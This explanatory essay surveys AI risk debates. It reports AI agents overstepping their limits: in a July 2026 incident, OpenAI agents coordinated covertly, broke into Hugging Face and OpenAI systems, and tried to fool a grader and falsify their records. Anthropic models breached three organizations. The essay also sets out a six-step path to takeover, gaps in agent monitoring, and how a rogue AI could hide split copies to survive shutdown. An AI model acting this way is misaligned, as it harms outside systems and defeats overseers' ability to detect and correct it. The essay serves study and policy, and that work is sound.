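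Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccines. One such cult, the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits and tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's account, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

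AI companies can train their models to refuse the cultist's request. But other groups can build models that don't refuse, and removing the safeguards from an existing model may be easy. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks alignment research may increase the danger, because it makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development.

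He uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists and becomes public, even a very small share of dangerous people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten million people could use it, and each had a one in 100 million chance of doing so in any year, the chance that somebody would use it is about 10 percent in the first year and 86 percent within twenty years.

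Nielsen agrees that people have usually dealt with new technologies by allowing them and fixing problems as they arose. He expects this to keep working in the short term, so people who worry about extinction will mostly seem to be wrong. This approach fails if the first serious problem is the final one, or if an attack is much easier to carry out than to defend against. He notes that some individuals now have far more destructive power than anyone did 7,000 years ago, and that laws and institutions improved enough to cope. He sees no guarantee that they will improve fast enough again.

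Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that even with a design, the cultist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and that companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Nielsen considers this the best objection to his scenario, but he expects superintelligence to reduce those requirements too. Scientists have also abandoned potentially catastrophic research before any accident occurred. Some who were working toward mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, publicly stopped after concluding that immune systems might not recognize the bacteria. However, they were a small group of experts whose work required rare skills.

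Nielsen, Kapoor and Narayanan all want much of the effort to go into stronger defenses and institutions outside the AI companies. But Nielsen's argument is a reason not to make models widely available if their safeguards can be removed, while Kapoor and Narayanan would use open models to strengthen defenders.

### What governments could do

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who find and report faults there. They also propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. Most of these measures would help whether the attacker was a person or an AI.

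They think governments have neglected such work because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Restricting AI companies can be as simple as an order from the president, and it places the cost on the companies that create the risk. This explanation weakens their case, because if the American government is too slow and divided to build resilience, people can't count on having it when they need it.

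Brian Jackson of the research organization RAND gives governments a more selfish reason to act. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that damaging AI accidents may become routine, and that countries should compete on the benefits they have left after paying for those accidents. Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from AI, and the first loses $40 billion a year to accidents. The second starts two years later but is better prepared and loses only $15 billion a year. Its total net gain will be larger within seven years of the first country's start.

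Jackson would spread the work among individuals, companies, local governments and national agencies, as in civil defense and the preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001. He focuses mostly on how organizations use AI, because the damage from an accident depends heavily on what they have connected the AI to. His argument concerns the many possible futures between abundance and extinction, so it doesn't depend on who is right about superintelligence. The same preparations could also raise what Sienicki and Sienicki call *Q*, the chance that humanity avoids a permanent outcome after a disaster.

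Jackson expects some accidents no matter what anyone does. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that people can't foresee all the ways small failures will combine in complex systems. When the parts are also tightly connected, a failure can spread before operators understand it. Adding fast AI agents to such systems leaves operators even less time. By this reasoning, a power company that wants its failures to stay correctable should keep spare capacity and staff who can run the grid by hand, even when AI could do the job more cheaply.

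## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and what followed

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. Humans stopped the attack, repaired the damage and studied what had gone wrong, so it is a real case of a misaligned AI failure that humans could correct. People disagree about how reassuring the case is, partly because the agents made little effort to hide from humans.

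### Two months of warning signs

The agents had begun getting around OpenAI's controls in May, during training. They all used an internal service to install software. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in that service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The agents could now communicate with each other, though OpenAI had intended most of them to work alone. By May 26, some had also reached the internet without permission.

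People at OpenAI noticed parts of this. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing the same service, but the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders handling the crash didn't realize that the agents had been communicating or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

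### An attack to learn about a grader

One of the tests that OpenAI resumed was ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can break into software. An agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

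*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company offers to the public.

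On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task set up a new message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched eventually used it, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours, they had found a shortcut that produced the right code for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the code, so they began looking for ways to fool the grader.

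The agents organized this work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents successfully tested this on a small scale.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day the agents got inside the company's systems, and by that afternoon about 700 of them had joined the attack.

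Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents meant to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think information about the grader mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. The attack was unnecessary either way, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained the code. The agents could have submitted the shortcut's answer and passed.

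Many agents recognized that they were doing something they shouldn't. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the events, reports that three agents considered warning a human and that METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

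Jakub Kraus hopes that imperfectly aligned agents will report each other. Some agents did object in July, but as far as anyone knows, their objections never reached a person.

### How it ended

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the attack itself, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had blocked its requests, because their safeguards didn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. That experience supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that defenders need access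 to open models.

The attack ended only partly because of good defense. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why so many stopped then. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the grader. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before the last recorded action against Hugging Face, on July 13.

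The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken credentials for several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the models or software available for public download.

The agents could probably have done far more harm than they did. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one machine to having administrator access in several groups of machines. An attacker trying to destroy data, demand a ransom or plant malicious code in widely used software would have had many opportunities, and the damage stayed small largely because the agents were pursuing a different goal.

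### The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached any OpenAI data.

Meanwhile, agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers and from there reached credentials for other internal services. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model. They got in by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

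An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate properly. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attackers. OpenAI told the public on July 21. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and rebuilt the cluster. It reported no effect on customer data or its products.

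OpenAI could do all this because the agents depended on computers it controlled. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models, but on July 29 they found and stopped another version they had overlooked.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated from this that they had records of just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

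Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and nobody could have read so much in the time available, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and accepting the agents' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Carlsmith had raised the same risk about AI monitors.

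OpenAI also limited what they could examine. They concentrated on July 7 to 13, which left out the July 19 intrusion, and they couldn't run the internal model themselves. They had no mandate to study how training produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter a great deal for judging whether people could correct the next failure.

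METR accepted no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

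### Three older break-ins at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to review its own records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had examined more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

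The causes were different from those at OpenAI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a configuration mistake in an outside firm's test environment, which had left the models connected to the internet. The models thought they were still attacking practice targets. Anthropic also reports in the update that the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

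These cases are weak evidence that Claude has dangerous goals, but better evidence of how easily people can miss a failure. Anthropic overlooked the earliest break-in, which happened in April, for about three months. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Anthropic found the incidents only after another company's failure gave it a reason to search.

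### The case for correctable failures

The Hugging Face attack is the kind of early, survivable failure that Christiano and Marks expected. The agents attacked a company over a test score, gained nothing and left a detailed record of their plans.

OpenAI used the record to identify four habits that contributed to the attack. The agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going when a task was impossible, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals. The company found that cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. It says it is now training models to stop when a task can't be done and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

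*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the attack a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had separated its agents from each other but given them all access to one shared service that was connected to the internet. Engineers have known for decades that attackers sometimes break out of isolated environments, and they normally add further barriers and monitoring to limit the harm. If Horatau is right, people already know how to prevent much of what went wrong.

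OpenAI's tests support that view. The model was more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI gave it the instructions and software setup used in its public product. The company also thinks its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests that way at the time. But it had improved the system using what it learned from the attack, so this estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch a new kind of failure.

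If Horatau is right that standard precautions would have prevented the attack, then one of the world's leading AI companies neglected them while testing how well its model could break into computers. That could be a reason for more pessimism, since it makes Galvanic's carelessness in the Sable story easier to believe.

### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to a takeover

Cotra came away much more worried. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader and paid little attention to the people who might later investigate. They made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning. Cotra thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had focused on human investigators. Future groups of agents might hide their actions better, and companies might play down what they find, so Cotra isn't sure people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

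The speed of the change also alarmed Cotra. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or found a file of answers. Compared with those cases, Cotra felt that the July attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so "more than halfway" is best read as alarm at how much more cooperative and ambitious the agents had become.

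Cotra's prediction is more specific. Within about six months of late August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be able to establish a rogue deployment inside an AI company and keep it hidden. That wouldn't itself be a takeover, but it could lead to one in stages:

1. Agents begin running inside the company without its knowledge.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could expose them.
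3. The company, unaware of this, continues to supply computing power and build more capable models.
4. The hidden agents recruit the new models and try to give them goals that suit the group.
5. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI.
6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on these systems, which gives the group a chance to seize power.

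The path is much like Agent-4's in *AI 2027*, but Cotra can point to real events that resemble the early stages. In July, agents pursued their own project on OpenAI's computers for days and gained administrator access. OpenAI didn't know what they were doing, but it had started their runs, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment. Agents running on another model then reused the access earlier agents had left behind. This is a small step toward recruiting new models, though the earlier agents may not have intended it. Nothing in July resembled the last two stages.

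The agents' motives are the weakest part of the argument that connects the July attack to a takeover. Hundreds of agents had been given similar impossible tasks, so they had the same reason to fool the grader. They might not share any reason to run a company for years. Much of the activity also ended when their runs did. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. OpenAI also found that some had stopped thinking about their assigned tasks and were gathering access and information that might be useful later, which is the kind of behavior instrumental convergence predicts. If future agents have longer-lasting goals, they could have a reason to keep such access after a test ends.

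Whether the July attack was the last clear warning depends on how many failures are still to come and how easily people can notice them. Suppose there will be five more serious failures before an AI is strong enough to win. If people have a 50 percent chance of noticing each one, they have a 97 percent chance of noticing at least one. If agents become more secretive and the chance of noticing each failure falls to 10 percent, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 41 percent. Even that may be too optimistic, because the failures might not be independent if agents found one reliable way to avoid detection and could use it every time.

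### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company published its account in late August. OpenAI also locked away the research model and stopped all work with it.

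The company began requiring staff to monitor agents' reasoning in every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For the most severe alerts, the people on duty have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule addresses what happened on June 27, when staff saw the agents' behavior and let the test continue.

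*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes an outside test that found the monitoring still had gaps. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system OpenAI was using as of July 21. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their work began. OpenAI had written in August that it was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs before the attack, so the two accounts may refer to different monitoring systems.

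In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the successor to the GPT-5.6 models. This is how correction should work. A failure exposes a weakness, outsiders test the repair and the company improves it. However, OpenAI invited the outsiders and decided what to do about their findings. The monitoring also relies heavily on agents' written reasoning. It would have worked in July because the agents wrote down their plans, but it would be less useful against agents that had learned not to.

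### What others did and proposed

California sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The case is undecided, but if California wins, AI companies will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such failures. In August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the federal law against computer hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. One of his readers answered that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in the Morris case, while OpenAI looked more reckless than malicious.

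A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law requiring AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. Governments could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would address part of Cotra's path by giving people time to examine a new model before it could influence its successors. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President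 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit.

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a loose agreement called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Shared alerts could be valuable, since OpenAI's announcement had led Anthropic to discover its own break-ins. But the signatories set no deadlines and agreed on no common limits to risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

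By early December, the companies involved had changed their own practices, but most of the other responses were requests, promises and an undecided lawsuit. Many people were already worried about automated AI research, so some of this might have happened without the attack.

### Whether the attack worked as a warning

In 2026, advocates of halting the development of more capable AI published eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. They applied these to AI-assisted pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. They left cases of AI escaping human control for later work. The table applies their conditions to the July attack.

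| Condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| The event happens | Yes |
| It leaves enough time to respond | Probably, though Cotra expects agents to become much more dangerous within months |
| It makes a strong impression | Mostly on specialists, since the public lost very little |
| It happens suddenly | Yes, although the signs had been building for two months |
| It surprises people | Yes, for some experts; Cotra hadn't expected anything on this scale |
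| People see AI as the cause | Yes, because OpenAI said so, though some blame ordinary security mistakes |
| It turns people against further AI development | Only partly |
| A suitable policy is ready | Proposals exist, but governments disagree about them |

The attack did well on the condition that AI's role be clear, because people had the agents' own messages. The advocates thought a pandemic would probably fail this condition, since people might never learn whether AI had helped to create the virus. The attack did worse at making an impression. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 a less sophisticated attack on Colonial Pipeline's billing systems led to fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States, and the White House became directly involved. The July attack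 was technically remarkable, but it did not disrupt daily life in this way.

The advocates also predicted that a cyberattack would lead people to use more AI for defense instead of restricting its development. Hugging Face concluded that defenders need their own capable AI, and OpenAI is using its models to search for weaknesses in its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would count these sensible responses as resilience. They reduce the danger from agents like those in July but do not slow the development of more capable ones.

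Before the attack, Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that people would learn much from this kind of event. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI misbehaves, its makers can't trace the cause as NASA did, and instead retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare.

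OpenAI's investigation found the holes in the company's security, the impossible tasks and the training run in which the agents' bad habits had become more common. Its explanation of the agents' behavior is much less complete. OpenAI knows that cheating increased during training and believes that rewarding it may have made the later behavior more likely, but it can't identify the part of the model responsible. So it can repair its network with some confidence, but it has to retrain its models and watch whether the behavior returns.

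Yudkowsky and Soares also expected that any disaster people survived would come from a fairly weak AI, and that companies would blame something other than the pursuit of superintelligence. Horatau's diagnosis does blame something else, but Horatau is an independent engineer, and much of the diagnosis is probably correct. An attack can result from bad security and still reveal something new about what agents will do. If people fix only the security, they may be unprepared for agents that can defeat better security.

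Yudkowsky and Soares use the Covid-19 pandemic as their main example of a wasted warning. Some researchers deliberately make viruses more dangerous to study them, and biologists had worried for years that one might escape from a laboratory. Nobody has settled whether Covid began that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 such work was still largely unrestricted around the world. They think political arguments over the pandemic may have made the problem harder to solve.

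Their example of a shock that did have large effects is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States then overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. By this reasoning, proposals like Amodei's could matter more after the next failure than they have after this one. For that to happen, there would have to be another failure that people notice and survive, and governments would have to act on it faster than they usually pass laws. If Cotra's estimate is right, agents might be able to hide inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

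## Stopping an AI that has spread across the world's networks

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they depended on computers it controlled. An AI that had copied itself onto other people's computers in many countries would be much harder to stop, although people often assume somebody could just switch it off.

Even an AI that stays inside its company has no single off switch. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) explains. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* imagines an OpenAI engineer discovering that GPT-4, a model from 2023, is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. To stop it, the company would have to turn off both ChatGPT and every service that lets customers' own software use the model. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies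 are reluctant to cut off their revenue, and that when AI models planned to steal copies of themselves, the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as the model being too incompetent to succeed.

AI companies are building better ways to stop their own agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. The software company MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. But a person or another AI has to notice the danger first. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in every run and caught only eight every time.

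These switches also can't reach a copy on a stranger's server. The owner may not know the copy is there, and may live in a country where neither the AI company nor its government has any authority. Deleting only some copies also achieves much less when the rest can copy themselves. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and people delete 99 percent of them. If every copy then makes one new copy a day, the remaining ten will become more than 1,000 within a week.

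*Can't we just unplug it?* adds that an AI might gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or become too useful for people to give up. It also notes that a worldwide shutdown would need many companies and governments to agree, and some of them might be benefiting from the AI.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Amodei thought such a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later swarms could cause more. He based this on the attack on Hugging Face and on how fast AI was improving. He thought a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable could have been catastrophic.

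Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that many security experts were skeptical. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also wanted to know what "take over" would mean in practice, which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, hadn't explained. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel was more worried, and thought a persistent swarm of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since it would only need to compromise a few widely used software suppliers.

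Dhamani and Madduluri could both be right, because agents could do enormous harm without controlling every network, and people could then use the networks that still worked to organize repairs. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars would also be less than the trillion-dollar disaster in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and he thought humanity would more likely than not keep its power even after a disaster that large.

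Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, sees a practical limit on such swarms and calls it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but AI agents need a model and a lot of computing power. The company behind a commercial model can cut the agents off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing.

Rogue agents might steal computing power instead of paying for it, but they would still need powerful machines, which are easier to find than hijacked doorbells and home routers. Lee's point is therefore a good reason to think people could stop a large swarm from operating, but a weaker reason to think they could get rid of it, because a cheap device that can't run a model may still be able to store part of one.

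### RAND's three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined last-resort measures against a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and that it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly by itself, which ruled out cutting power to particular data centers and anything that required long negotiations.

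The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a burst of energy that causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts through an antenna one centimeter long, which may be enough to destroy small components. However, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have walls that shield them well. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without detonating a weapon. Only the area directly below the explosion gets close to the full effect. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

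The pulse would also hit the electrical grid, and people need electricity at least as much as the AI does. If the AI had backups or shielded robots, people might badly harm themselves without stopping it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If people knew where the AI was, they could cut the power there instead.

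Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and an AI might build its own routes through smaller networks.
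- **Names.** The domain name system turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organizations run the servers at the top of this system, nine of them based in the United States. If those servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies expired. But an AI could simply use the numbers.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

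All three would interrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of other essential services. They would also leave the AI on the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet. Vermeer thinks the attack on names is the most practical, but it would also be the easiest for a capable AI to get around.

Finally, people could send specialized AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up computing power on pointless calculations. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue copies and delete them. Its makers could give it whole data centers, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. But it would also need to break into computers, spread and adapt to an opponent. Vermeer suspects that a hunter/killer AI independent enough to win might be too independent to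 control. An emergency switch could help people control it, though the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Vermeer thinks specialized AI is the most likely of the three options to work, but it is highly speculative, and he doubts that any of them would be reliable. He suggests combining them, starting with specialized AI and keeping the pulse for last, but warns that even this might not be enough. His pessimism applies to what one country could improvise in a crisis. He deliberately left out the options that many governments would have if they had agreed beforehand how to cut power and isolate networks in their own territory.

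### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A crisis of this kind might begin before anyone knows that an AI is involved. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency that explored this possibility. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times in 2025, each time with a different group playing the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

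In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants don't know who is responsible, but they have to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

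In all four runs, the participants' choices depended on who they thought was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States couldn't easily prepare to fight China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the right response a week later.

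The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own many of these systems, and some come from abroad. Some participants thought the machines would need physical switches, because an attacker who had taken over the software could ignore a command to stop.

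Many participants in the exercise thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence about a real attack, because the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence that experienced people would disagree about what to do until they knew who was responsible. The attack on Hugging Face supports this concern. OpenAI didn't discover that the agents were its own until nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems, even though they had kept detailed records and hadn't tried to frame anyone.

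Communication between governments could make a wrong guess less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry a warning quickly, but the recipients would still have to believe it.

### Containment, then removal

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, offers a more complete plan for cases in which recovery is extremely costly but possible. He divides these into adversarial losses of control, in which an AI deliberately resists people, and accidental ones, which result from how systems interact, for example when AI agents react to each other too quickly for humans to follow.

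An adversarial AI can adapt to whatever people do, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation. Each step is harsher than the last, requires approval from higher up, and stays in place until people confirm the threat is gone. For accidents, he prefers circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs set up in advance, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices fall too fast. He sorts incidents into three severity classes by how much people have to shut down.

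| Class | What people shut down | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data center at most | Watch it more closely and isolate particular systems | Automatic cutoffs at one facility |
| 1 | Data centers, networks or robots over a wider area | Deny it computing power and connections, with other countries' help | National emergency shutdowns |
| 2 | Power and other essential infrastructure | Accept catastrophic damage to prevent a permanent loss | Shutdowns across several countries, though a false alarm could be disastrous |

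As a rough rule, people should use a class of measures once the incident threatens to do about as much damage as the measures would.

As an adversarial case, suppose an AI escapes from an American company and rents servers in four countries. The company isolates its own data center, a Class 0 measure, but copies of the AI are already running elsewhere. The four governments then move to Class 1, shutting down the affected data centers and cutting their connections. This stops the copies and contains the AI, though it may not eliminate it. It also halts the shops and delivery companies that used the same data centers.

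Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could prepare for this. Before its capture, the AI splits its files among the phones and computers in people's homes, along with a small program that follows the news. When the news reports that governments are restoring the networks, the program reassembles the AI and gives it instructions that the AI wrote earlier. The AI would run slowly, but it would know how its first attempt had failed.

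People therefore have to remove the AI before they restore the networks. Even if investigators had a 99.9 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 hidden copies, they would have only a 37 percent chance of finding them all. Gruetzemacher would save Vermeer's hunter/killer AI for this stage, because it couldn't cut off a rogue AI's resources fast enough to contain it. The surest method is to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but he doubts that people would do so unless the AI had already nearly destroyed humanity.

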